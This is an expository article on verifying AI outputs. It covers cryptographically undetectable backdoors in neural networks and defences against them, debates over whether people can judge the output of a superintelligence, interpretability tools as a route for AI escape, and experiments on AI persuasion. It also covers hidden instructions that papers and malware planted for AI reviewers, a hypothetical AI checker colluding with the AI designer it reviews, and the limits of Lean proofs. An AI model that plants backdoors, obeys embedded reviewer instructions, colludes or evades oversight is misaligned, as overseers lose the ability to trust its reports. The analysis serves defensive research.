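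An inspector with unlimited computing power could find z by trying every pattern. But finding it would not prove that the table was tampered with, because an honest table contains about as many such patterns. The model has a backdoor because the attacker knows one of its patterns, and that knowledge leaves almost no trace in the model.

This backdoor gives the attacker much less control than Snoogle had. With the secret, the attacker can make two different inputs look nearly the same to the model, but can't choose the model's answer. This could help someone alter an image without triggering a monitoring system. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether stronger control is possible. They also propose a benign use, in which a developer reveals z to prove who trained a model.

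Bogdanov and colleagues tried the method on small greyscale pictures of clothing, with a first layer that compressed 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A simple classifier using the model's outputs identified about 89% of test pictures correctly. Adding the secret pattern to a picture of an ankle boot barely changed the output. The change was much smaller than the difference between the outputs for that boot and another boot. But √(256/784) is about 0.57, so the theorem guarantees very little for a network of this shape. They leave exact figures for particular sizes to future work.

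In separate tests on single tables, the planted pattern gave results hundreds of millions of times closer to zero than the best pattern three search methods could find. These backdoors were stronger than the theorem allows for, and at that strength they are no longer statistically undetectable. They may still be undetectable to any efficient test, but nobody has proved this.

### Attempts on practical image classifiers

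In 2026, two groups tried to extend the one-layer ReLU construction to networks that people use. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, add a faint signal to a few columns of weights in the last layers of a trained image classifier, then add random noise to the same columns to hide it. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer in 93.5% to 99.6% of cases, depending on the type of network. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 across all the networks and image collections tested.

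They also have a proof, but it compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has the same kind of noise added. An inspector who can't tell those two apart may still be able to tell both from a model straight out of training. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) objects that the noised model would not occur naturally. Choudhary and colleagues answer that the noised model behaves just like the original and contains no backdoor, so a sound detector ought to accept it.

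That standard is reasonable for a public website that must not reject harmless models. It is less persuasive for the laboratory, whose engineers know they never added noise to their own model and could treat any sign of noise as evidence of tampering.

Eggen and colleagues plant a backdoor without adding noise. If a network can tell ships from trucks, the numbers it computes must already contain a direction that separates the two. The attacker strengthens the weights along a simplified version of that direction, then designs a small change to an image of a ship that makes the network classify it as a truck. In tests on 16 combinations of network, image collection and target, the networks gave the attacker's chosen answer for between 85% and 100% of the altered images. Neural Cleanse, a well-known trigger-inversion detector, missed the backdoor in all 16.

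The same altered images often fooled the clean networks too, in one case 96% of the time, so the backdoor sometimes added little. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by as much as nine points. One defence, which limits the size of the weights, cut the attack's success rate from 88% to 35% on one network. Eggen and colleagues assume that the inspector can't train a clean model for comparison, and they conjecture that the backdoor is undetectable but haven't proved it.

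| Construction | Networks covered | Access the inspector may have | Support for undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any | Black-box | Proof, if one-way functions exist |
| Tampered random numbers | One hidden layer of random features | White-box | Proof, if lattice problems (cosine version) or planted clique (ReLU version) are hard |
| Obfuscated network | Any, if honest producers obfuscate too | White-box | Proof, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
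| Frozen random first layer | Deep networks that meet three conditions | White-box, with unlimited computing | Proof without any hardness assumption |
| Faint signal under noise | Trained image classifiers | White-box | Proof against a noised clean model only, if sparse PCA is hard; tests |
| Strengthened class direction | Trained image classifiers | White-box | Tests and a conjecture |

### Do the assumptions still hold?

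As of early December 2026, the published evidence has not overturned the assumptions about lattice cryptography that some undetectable backdoors rely on. On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an internal version of Claude. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one paper describes a new attack by quantum computer and the other three support the security of lattice-based systems.

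The attack concerns structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes encryption faster. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on the mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices, and no better attack using ordinary computers on either kind of lattice. The backdoor proofs assume only that problems on arbitrary lattices are hard, so a weakness specific to structured lattices doesn't affect the proofs.

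In a second announcement, on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". They said the new post-quantum standards, which governments want everyone to adopt, are unaffected. Even if the weaknesses affect a popular signature scheme, the signature backdoor would still work, because an attacker can use any secure scheme. Obfuscation is more exposed because its best-founded constructions rely partly on elliptic-curve methods that a large quantum computer could break. The announcement describes the new weaknesses too broadly to tell whether they affect those methods.

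Neither announcement concerns planted cliques. The conjecture that they are hard to find was always a weaker basis for security, because a known method finds them in time that grows faster than any fixed power of n, but not enormously faster.

If lattice problems turned out to be easy, the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues would remain just as undetectable, because their proof that it is undetectable doesn't assume that any problem is hard. But the attacker might no longer be the only one who could use it, since other people could then find patterns like z.

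### What the proofs do not cover

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted source must assume the risk of a backdoor. For a customer with black-box access, this follows directly from the signature construction. The conclusion has much less support for someone with all the weights, because the white-box proofs either concern unusual networks or compare the backdoored model with a noised or obfuscated one. Training an ordinary language model changes the weights in all its layers, and nobody can describe mathematically which weights honest training is likely to produce. Without such a description, it is hard even to state what a backdoored model should be indistinguishable from.

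The nearest result for language models is weaker. As Eggen and colleagues explain, Draguns and others (2024) used cryptographic functions to build a backdoor into transformers, the type of network behind current language models. No efficient procedure can trigger the backdoor without the key, even with access to the weights. But the backdoor isn't fully white-box undetectable, so an inspector might still notice that something was there.

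The effects in the proofs are also narrow. In most of them, a secret change to the input changes the model's answer, and in one it leaves the output almost unchanged. Testers can't find the trigger because only the holder of a key can produce it. A model with an aim of its own, such as sabotaging its developers whenever it has a chance, would have to act in situations that arise without anyone sending a key. Testers can try to create those situations. They often fail in the auditing games, but that is evidence about current methods, and better ones might succeed. Some hidden aims may still be undetectable, and the theorems don't settle whether any are.

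Another gap is that the sparse PCA assumption describes what happens as layers get larger, so it doesn't establish how hard it is to find the secret direction in a particular network. In a layer with 512 inputs, the assumption allows a direction that involves 22 of them, but also one that involves only four. There are about 10^38 possible sets of 22 inputs but fewer than three billion sets of four, which a computer can search quickly.

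Finally, the inspector in the formal definition sees only the model and sometimes the training data and random numbers. Even if a backdoor is invisible in the weights, a real inspector may still find evidence in the laboratory's logs and backups that somebody changed a file.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An inspector who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to stop it from working. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a method called immunisation, in which the user gives the model several copies of an input, each with random noise added, and averages the answers. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change to the input, the original and altered inputs get nearly the same average, so the change has almost no effect. This holds for any model, however it was designed.

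The averaged answers remain accurate only if similar applicants deserve similar decisions. More noise gives more protection but makes the answers less accurate. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger changes, or encode the signature so that it survives some damage.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024), extends the idea by using known structure in the correct answers. The simplest case is a linear rule, where f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). A user who wants f(x) picks a random r, asks the model about x + r and about r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If r is drawn from a suitable distribution, each question looks random on its own, so an attacker who has prepared x has no control over what the model receives.

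Suppose the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, including all the triggers. Then the chance that either of the two answers is wrong is at most 2%. If the user repeats this with 15 different values of r and takes the majority result, the chance of error is less than one in a billion. The user doesn't need to see the weights or know whether there is a backdoor, and even the signature check is useless to the attacker.

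The four researchers prove results of this kind for rules that are close to linear or polynomial functions, or are dominated by a few strong wave-like patterns. They make assumptions about the correct answers rather than the model, which is sensible when an attacker may have built the model. But someone who knows that the correct rule is nearly linear could often learn it without outside help. No comparable rule is known for writing good code or answering questions, so the method doesn't yet apply to language models.

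### When the defender wins

In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu (2024) use a game to study which kinds of function a defender can protect. The attacker starts with a function, receives a randomly chosen input as the trigger, and must produce a new function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original almost everywhere else. The defender receives a function and one input, and must say whether that input is the trigger. The defender therefore only has to recognise an attempt to use a backdoor, not find the backdoor in advance.

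With unlimited computing power, the outcome depends essentially on how flexible the class of functions is. The VC dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of yes and no answers. The less flexible the class, the harder it is to change a function's answer on one input without changing its answers on others.

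A defender with limited computing power can win whenever the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that a fast algorithm can learn its functions from examples. The defender runs the suspect function on many random inputs and trains a new function to reproduce the outputs. Those inputs are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the new function learns the normal behaviour without the backdoor. If the two functions give different outputs on a new input, the defender treats that input as a probable trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues do something similar when they train a clean language model to imitate a suspect one.

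A defender can protect any learnable class of programs, and some classes that are not learnable. Small decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are easier to defend than to learn. An attacker who wants to change the answer on one random input and almost no others has to add a branch that very few inputs reach, and the defender can check whether an input reaches such a branch. But if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, no efficient defender can protect the class of all programs of moderate size, because the attacker can obfuscate the change.

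A large language model can in principle contain very complicated programs, which favours the attacker. But ordinary training has to find the weights from examples, which may make honest models easier to learn, though nobody has shown how learnable they are. The defender's guarantee also depends on the trigger being random. An attacker who can choose the trigger may pick an unusual input on which an honest imitation of the model would probably disagree with it anyway. The defender would then have trouble telling the attack from an ordinary mistake.

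## Can a person safely read and judge the output of a more capable system?

A person can judge some outputs of a far more capable system with near certainty and others hardly at all, depending mostly on whether they have a test that covers everything they care about. Current evidence suggests that reading such an output is about as risky as listening to a very good advocate who may be lying. Nobody knows whether that would hold for a system far beyond today's.

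The difficulty of judging an output and the danger of reading it are separate problems, though people often discuss them together. An engineer who can't judge a new chip design can decline to build it and lose only the time spent. But if reading the accompanying report could persuade the engineer to act against their own interests, they might no longer want to decline. An output can also be easy to check and still risky to read, like a correct calculation with forty pages of persuasive commentary.

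### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), published on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, makes the best-known case that people can't establish by inspection whether the output of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have good consequences. Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with an AGI that is smarter than people. He argues that it would consider options that never occur to them, and that the effects of its output would depend on the real world, which people only partly understand. An AI that understood its own situation could also choose what to show people in order to mislead them, even about how capable it was.

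Yudkowsky also argues that an output people could fully check would not be useful enough. Suppose they want the AI to do something they can't, such as preventing anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Its plan would have to draw on some fact that people don't know, or they could have made the plan without it, so their own knowledge wouldn't be enough to work out everything the plan would do. They could foresee every effect only if the AI were much weaker than people in that field, since nobody could be sure of foreseeing everything that an equally clever and hostile human might put in a plan. He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold.

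Yudkowsky doesn't think making such an AI safe is impossible in principle. He expects that people with unlimited retries would find out within a hundred years which ideas work. He worries that a mistake could leave nobody alive to correct it.

People can sometimes check a result without foreseeing every step, so the argument about usefulness seems hasty. A beginner can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can recognise checkmate. However, the rules of chess define what counts as winning, and few real plans have such a definition of success.

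### Is checking easier than producing?

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in 2022 that Yudkowsky was probably wrong about this and far too confident. In almost every field of research and development, Christiano thinks, checking work is much easier than producing it. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. Physicists can confirm that general relativity fits the observations far more easily than they could have invented it. And the buyer of a supposed quantum computer can run experiments on it. (Christiano was not very reassuring about AI overall. He put the risk of people losing control to it at around 20%.)

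In most of these examples, the producer wanted the work to be good. A hostile producer can put all its effort into hiding one flaw, while the inspector has to search everywhere. Christiano accepts this, but argues that people can get help with the search. Finding a security hole in a large program is very hard, but confirming one someone else has found is usually easy, and the finder can settle any doubt by using it to attack the program. Jan Leike similarly argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that a person may be unable to find the subtle bugs in a large AI-written program, but can much more easily judge whether a bug that another AI points out is real.

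The evidence is mixed on whether people reliably recognise a correct explanation of a flaw when they are given one. Christiano looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest and found the tricks fairly easy to recognise after somebody had explained them. But Wheeler found that even the organiser of the Obfuscated V contest had published wrong or misleading explanations of some entries. In Shenoy and colleagues' audits of sabotaged research, people made poor use of the AI audits they were given.

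Alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that checking is hard even when nobody is hostile. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he expects that if he closely researched an object in his house, such as his refrigerator, desk or water bottle, he would usually find flaws that made his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. He didn't notice them when he bought it because he didn't know what to look for, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix them. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to have the same trouble.

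His other examples are closer to an inspector's work. When a contractor sends him a large piece of code, he could in principle use formal tools to prove that it does what he wants, but stating exactly what he wants would usually take at least as much work as writing the code. When he reads a medical paper, he can look for suspicious statistics or clumsily invented data, but the paper alone doesn't contain enough information to tell whether the result is right. Checking can fail even in hindsight. If a hundred people each build one part of a product and it doesn't work, one of them may be unable to tell whether their own part caused the failure.

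Many people who think that checking is easier than producing have in mind P ≠ NP, a conjecture in computer science. It implies that some problems are much harder to solve than to check, but it covers only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Choosing the best refrigerator isn't such a problem, because Wentworth can't write down precisely what "best" means for him. Some other tasks are easier to do than to check. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

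Christiano answers that a customer can reject any program that isn't obviously right and ask for a simpler one. This works well against a careless producer, but a hostile one would look for an incorrect program that seems obviously right.

Much of the disagreement is about how reliably inspectors must catch sabotage. Christiano says that delegating work to AI requires a meaningful chance of catching sabotage, not near certainty. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance of catching each act of sabotage. If an AI sabotages ten separate tasks, the chance that they catch it at least once is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, and they can then stop using it. But if a single act can do irreparable damage, the AI has an 80% chance of succeeding. A modest detection rate may therefore be enough for a long series of small tasks, but not for the single decisive act that Yudkowsky has in mind. Even Wentworth, who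 is almost certain that Christiano is wrong about checking, thinks there is a significant chance that people will successfully delegate most alignment work to AI.

### A factorisation and a plan

A computer can multiply two 1,000-digit prime numbers in a split second. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) explains that recovering the two primes from their product is practically impossible, and that the security of the internet depends on this. If a hostile AI did find the primes, an inspector could check its answer by multiplying them, comparing the result with the original number, and running a standard test that both are prime. Anyone can do the same check with smaller numbers, for example to confirm that 8,633 is 89 × 97.

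This check covers the whole claim, regardless of how the AI found the answer or why it gave it. Every whole number above 1 has only one set of prime factors, so the AI can choose only the order in which to list them. If a problem has several correct answers, the AI gains some influence by choosing which one to give, as Christiano noted in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010).

Even so, the inspector can't use the check to determine whether it is wise to have the answer. If the product is part of a bank's encryption key, anyone with the correct factors could impersonate the bank.

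Suppose the AI proposes a plan to prevent blackouts in a country's electricity grid. The plan would replace the control software at 400 substations, change the order in which power stations shut down during a fault and give the maintenance contract to a different firm. Engineers can check the costs and test the plan in a simulator, but the simulator includes only what its programmers thought to include. Some effects depend on how people, including the new firm's staff, react. If the plan would do harm only during a rare kind of storm, a successful first year is weak evidence that it is safe. The country has only one grid, so nobody can compare what happens with and without the plan.

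The engineers could try the new software at one substation, keep the old version ready and ask a second AI to look for problems. These precautions are very useful against honest mistakes. But a hostile planner could expect a trial, make sure it went well and save the harm for a later step that nobody can reverse. The engineers could also remove every step they don't fully understand. This would be safer, but those steps may be the reason the AI's plan was better than their own, which supports Yudkowsky's argument about usefulness.

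Most of the work laboratories want from AI is harder to check than a factorisation and easier to check than the grid plan. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, although anyone can quickly see whether it works. But a visitor sees only that the pages load and the photographs appear. A payload like the one in XZ Utils would pass this test because it does nothing an ordinary user can see.

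### Attacks through interpretability tools

If people can't rely on what an AI shows them, they can try to read its internal activity with interpretability tools. Thane Ruthenis argued in *Interpretability Tools Are an Attack Channel* (2022) that this would give the AI another way to attack. His argument has four premises:

1. The AI is a superintelligence, far more capable than people, and its aims conflict with theirs.
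2. The tool's input is the AI's own internal activity, so the AI can affect what the tool processes by changing what it thinks.
3. The tool will be too complex for anyone to prove that it has no exploitable flaws, so it will have some.
4. A sufficiently capable AI will find one of these flaws and think in a pattern that acts as malware when the tool reads it.

If people study the tool's output, the AI can take control of the machine that runs the tool and try to escape from there. If the tool is part of an automatic training process, it probably has permission to change the AI's weights, so the AI could use it to rewrite itself. Ruthenis concludes that developers have to make an AI safe before it becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it could corrupt any tool they used on it.

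Ruthenis supports the fourth premise by pointing out that people have already made DNA that attacks the computer processing it. But Ney and colleagues, who made that DNA, had planted the flaw it exploited. An AI would also need to know how the tool works and control its own activations precisely enough to write an attack in them, which is probably much harder than writing a malicious file.

The third premise is also weaker for some tools than for others. Many tools mainly do arithmetic on lists of numbers whose length depends only on the model's design and the amount of text. The arithmetic follows the same steps whatever the numbers are, so an attacker has far fewer ways to exploit it than to exploit a parser that takes lengths and addresses from a file. The surrounding software is more vulnerable, especially if it asks another AI to summarize text from the model.

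A commenter objected to the third premise, arguing that programmers can make a narrow, well-defined interface with no security flaws, and that this is much easier than securing the AI or its training environment. The programmers would have to avoid memory-unsafe languages such as C, and some large pieces of software they might have liked to use. The commenter acknowledged that the AI could still trick people into breaking the security, but argued that it could not escape a system that simply cuts the power when it detects a particular plan, unless that system is badly designed.

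Ruthenis agreed that this kind of automatic switch is pretty secure, but argued that it wouldn't help, because a superintelligence would break the tool so that the switch never triggered. This objection concerns the tool's accuracy rather than the safety of the inspector's machine. Engineers can examine a small interface thoroughly and perhaps prove that it is safe. But to trust the tool's reports, they would have to know that it can never report a hostile plan as harmless, and nobody knows how to prove that. Yudkowsky warns that training can make this worse, because developers who train an AI against a detector of bad thoughts partly teach it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

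Another commenter suggested weighing each tool's expected scientific benefit against the risk that it helps the AI escape. This favours tools that reveal a lot through a narrow channel. Ruthenis also agreed that the argument applies to an actual superintelligence, not the more limited systems that might come soon. For a laboratory studying today's models, an ordinary flaw in the software that loads the model file is a more pressing danger.

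### The textbook

A printed page can't exploit a flaw in software, but it might still harm its reader. In 2010, commenters on Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* argued about how serious that harm could be. Christiano had proposed running a hostile superintelligence in encrypted form, so that it could influence the world only through an output that had passed an automatic test. One commenter doubted that anyone could write such a test and suggested asking for a textbook instead. The book would teach people how to build a safe AI, with exercises, so that they could do the work themselves and understand every step. The commenter implied, with heavy irony, that the book could still fool its readers.

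Christiano thought that letting people read such a book was clearly absurd, because it would give the AI a very powerful channel to the outside world. The commenter then suggested that several generations of researchers each write a new textbook for the next, hoping that any fragile manipulation in the original would be lost in the rewriting. Christiano answered that a book able to take over its reader's mind could also make the reader write another such book.

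Another commenter thought that this was good material for science fiction and argued that, however intelligent the AI was, text and diagrams read slowly from a page could not quickly and reliably "hack" anyone. A few volunteers could read the book first. If it harmed them, others could isolate and perhaps treat them, since the volunteers would still have only ordinary human intelligence.

The reply was that people have already written such books and "they call them bibles". Such a book needs only an appealing idea and an imperfectly rational reader, not a trick that works on the brain directly. The sceptic was asked how confident a reader could be of noticing if the book failed to address a gap in its theory, so that anyone who followed it would build a dangerous AI. The sceptic answered "Not confident at all", and wouldn't have trusted such a textbook even from well-meaning human experts,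 because the sceptic thought the difficulty lay in choosing the right axioms, not in proving theorems from them.

By the end, the two sides nearly agreed. The sceptic doubted that a page could disable a reader but accepted that it could mislead one, and a misleading textbook would be enough for a hostile author. Reading slowly offers little protection, because a false assumption can fit in one sentence. Volunteer readers help only if the damage is visible, and someone the book has convinced of a subtle mistake will seem well.

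Yudkowsky goes further than the sceptic and thinks a much smarter system could probably escape human control just by producing outputs for people to look at. He points to optical illusions and hypnosis as signs that people understand their own minds poorly. But an optical illusion doesn't give its designer control over what the viewer does next, so these examples are only weak evidence that a system could escape this way.

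### How persuasive are AI systems now?

Recent experiments have measured ordinary persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and earned more if they persuaded people. In text conversations about British policy, they moved people's agreement 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale than a chat about an unrelated topic did. The AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

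The AI models had this lead mainly because they supplied more information. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI model to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI that beat them. An inspector could impose similar limits on an AI producer, but the AI would still be as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

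Political opinions can't be marked right or wrong, but an inspector usually wants to know whether something is true. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people quiz questions with two possible answers and paid them for answering correctly. People who worked alone got 70.2% right. This fell to 62.4% when a human partner argued for the wrong answer, and to 55.1% when the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Quiz takers knew that their partner's help might be unreliable, but they weren't allowed to look anything up. An inspector can run tests and consult other people, which should help a great deal wherever a test exists.

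The quiz takers became more careful with experience, and the share who followed Claude to a wrong answer fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each further question. Liu and colleagues found no such decline with human persuaders. This is mildly reassuring, but Claude argued for wrong answers about half the time, whereas a hostile AI could give honest help for months and lie only once, when it mattered.

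Warning people that an AI will try to persuade them may not protect them much. In *Just the Facts* (2026), AI models argued with people who believed conspiracy theories. Belief fell by 9.1 points among participants who knew the AI would try to change their minds. This drop was not detectably smaller than the drop among participants who weren't warned, though the warning could have weakened the effect by up to about six points. Roughly halving conversation length made no clear difference either. The effect became clearly weaker only when the AI could not use evidence or reasoned counterarguments. The persuasion seems to come mostly from facts, so an inspector has good reason to check the facts an AI offers and to ask which ones it left out.

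Covert persuasion seems much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people an AI assistant for everyday use. For some of them, the assistant quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation on the subject moved other participants' views by 0.36. Natural chances to raise the subject were rare, and 40% of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

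When an inspector discusses an artefact with the AI that made it, the subject is whether to trust the artefact. This is closer to the open conversation, so the larger effect is probably the better guide. A laboratory can reduce the risk by having inspectors write down their own assessment before they read the AI's arguments, or by giving the final decision to someone who never talks to the AI.

Skilled people also produce the kinds of effects seen in these experiments, so the results support those who expect AI systems to persuade by ordinary means. They are weak evidence about whether a far more capable system could influence its readers in stranger ways, because none of the models tested was superintelligent.

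### Text written for the AI reviewer

Inspectors increasingly ask an AI assistant to read an artefact first. This protects them from some persuasion, but the assistant may follow instructions it finds in the artefact.

People have already tried to influence AI reviewers by placing messages in the material under review. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 research papers from 14 academic institutions contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to assess them favourably. One author defended the practice as a countermeasure against lazy reviewers who hand their work to an AI. In June 2025 the security firm Check Point described malware containing a message to any AI model that analysed it, apparently meant to make the model classify the file as harmless. The message didn't work in the firm's tests.

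That failure is only slightly reassuring. An attacker who knows which model a laboratory uses can often get access to the same one and try thousands of messages in private, which nobody can do with a human reviewer. A message that works on one copy of the model will probably work on the others, so a second opinion should come from a different model. It also helps to remove anything a human reader wouldn't see before the assistant reads the artefact, but this doesn't protect against misleading text in plain view.

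Yudkowsky describes a more extreme version, in which the text contains an offer to the reviewer. One superintelligence designs a machine and another checks the design for its human owners. The designer hides something in the design that only the checker is clever enough to notice, such as code for a new AI that would share power between the two. The checker then has a reason to approve the design. No current model is known to have done this, but the possibility is a reason to doubt that adding AI reviewers always makes a check stronger.

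Text aimed at the assistant also weakens the approach that Christiano and Leike recommend, in which an AI points out flaws and a person confirms them. The person can dismiss a false alarm after looking at the line in question, but has nothing to look at if something in the artefact has misled the assistant into reporting no flaws. A laboratory should therefore take an assistant's specific findings seriously but give much less weight to a report of no flaws.

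## What can be accepted without reading it?

An inspector can accept an artefact without reading it if a machine can check everything the inspector needs to know about it. For example, a machine can confirm a factorisation by multiplying the two primes. Most useful work doesn't come with such a check, but for software and mathematics, the producer can often supply a proof that a simple program can check.

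### Proof-carrying code

In 1996 the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee described *proof-carrying code*. The producer sends a program together with a proof that it meets a specification, and the receiver runs a small checker that accepts or rejects the proof. Suppose the program adds up a list of ten numbers, whose positions the computer counts from 0 to 9:

```
total = 0
i = 0
while i < 10:
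    total = total + list[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The specification is that the program must never read outside the list. The producer's proof rests on one claim, that i is between 0 and 10 at the start of each pass through the loop. The checker confirms that this holds at the start, when i is 0. It then confirms that if the claim holds and i is less than 10, i is at most 9, so the program reads inside the list. Adding 1 gives at most 10, so the claim also holds for the next pass. Finding the right claim for a large program can take ingenuity, but confirming it takes only simple steps like these.

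A hostile producer might change `i < 10` to `i <= 10`, so that the last pass reads whatever the computer stores after the list, perhaps part of a password. The checker would then have to confirm that any number up to 10 is at most 9, which is false, so it would reject the proof. No other claim would help the producer, because the program does read outside the list. If the checker works, the receiver can therefore run any program the checker accepts, regardless of who wrote it or why.

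In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) applies this argument to AI. It doesn't matter how much nonsense a language model writes while looking for a proof, because the checker rejects invalid attempts and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code without one.

But the proof covers only what is in the specification. If the producer changes the last line to add 2 instead of 1, the program skips every second number and gets the wrong total. The checker will still accept the program if it comes with the claim that i is between 0 and 11.

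### What the proofs for 123 libraries cover

Until recently, such proofs took so much expert work that hardly any software had one. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude has proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

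The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes in open-source software by using small test programs to feed malformed input to each library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 of these test programs. They show that each program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition that programmers write into the code because it should always hold). Testing could never establish this, because there are too many possible inputs to try.

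For a library that decodes pictures, such a proof would rule out attacks that use a false length in a file to overwrite the program's memory, as long as the file reaches the library the same way as the test data. Nobody could have proved this for the GGUF parser while it still had its overflow. Claude had to patch bugs in some of the 123 libraries before it could complete the proofs.

The proof would not show that the library decodes the picture correctly, and it would not cover functions that the test program never calls. It also applies to a single-threaded program compiled for RISC-V, a family of chips much less common than Intel-compatible chips, and relies on a mathematical model of the chip and of Linux.

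A proof like this might not have ruled out the backdoor in XZ Utils, which appeared only in builds for Intel-compatible machines. A proof about the RISC-V version would have been correct but irrelevant. Even a proof about the Intel version might not have helped, because a payload can let an attacker log in without crashing or misusing memory.

The difference in chips matters less than it used to. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof that covers a whole Linux process running an Intel-compatible program. Proofs about compiled code also remove the need to trust the compiler. A compiler like Thompson's could still add a backdoor, but the backdoor could not violate the property that was proved.

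### What people still have to read

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that when proofs take little effort to produce, the work shifts to writing the specification. Someone has to decide what the program should do and which assumptions about its surroundings are safe.

Mathematicians have the same problem with theorem statements. Many now use Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, usually by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a program called the kernel does this checking.

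A formal proof can save a lot of reading. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. A reader who trusts Lean's kernel to check the proof needs to read only the theorem's statement, which is about one line long, and the definitions it depends on. These definitions cover little more than whole numbers and powers.

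But even a one-line theorem statement can mislead. The Goldbach conjecture states that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a deliberately faulty version in Lean. It requires the sum of the two primes minus the target to be zero, rather than requiring the sum to equal the target. Lean's ordinary whole numbers have no negatives, so 6 − 20 comes out as 0, and the primes 3 and 3 pass for every even target from 6 upwards. Six separate kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written is true.

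Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* collects small Lean files with similar tricks, several of which seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Automated tools can catch the files that covertly add an assumption or skip the kernel. Three others pass every automated check, and a person can catch them only by reading the statement and its definitions.

The ordinary-language proof that comes with a formal one needs separate checking. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that the two versions of OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow did not correspond. An AI system translating a proof into Lean succeeds when Lean's kernel accepts the result, so it may replace a faulty step with one that works. That does no harm to a reader who only needs the theorem, but a reader who wants to reuse the written argument can't rely on the kernel's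 approval.

People don't always do even this limited reading. About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), AI-generated Lean code needs certain tests before anyone can rely on it, and nobody had yet run them systematically on this collection. An inspector can avoid much of the problem by writing the statement with standard definitions before the producer starts work, then accepting only a proof of exactly that statement.

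### When the checker is wrong

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid proof, produced with AI assistance, that Lean's kernel accepted. Kleppmann had written that getting an invalid proof past a checker was "virtually impossible". Kumar's proof seemed to disprove the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving and tripling numbers. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, which can be used to prove any statement.

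*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the kernel dropped unused parts of certain definitions before checking them, so an invalid expression in those parts escaped the check. The underlying logic was sound, and the error was in the program that applied it. The developers had a fix ready within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

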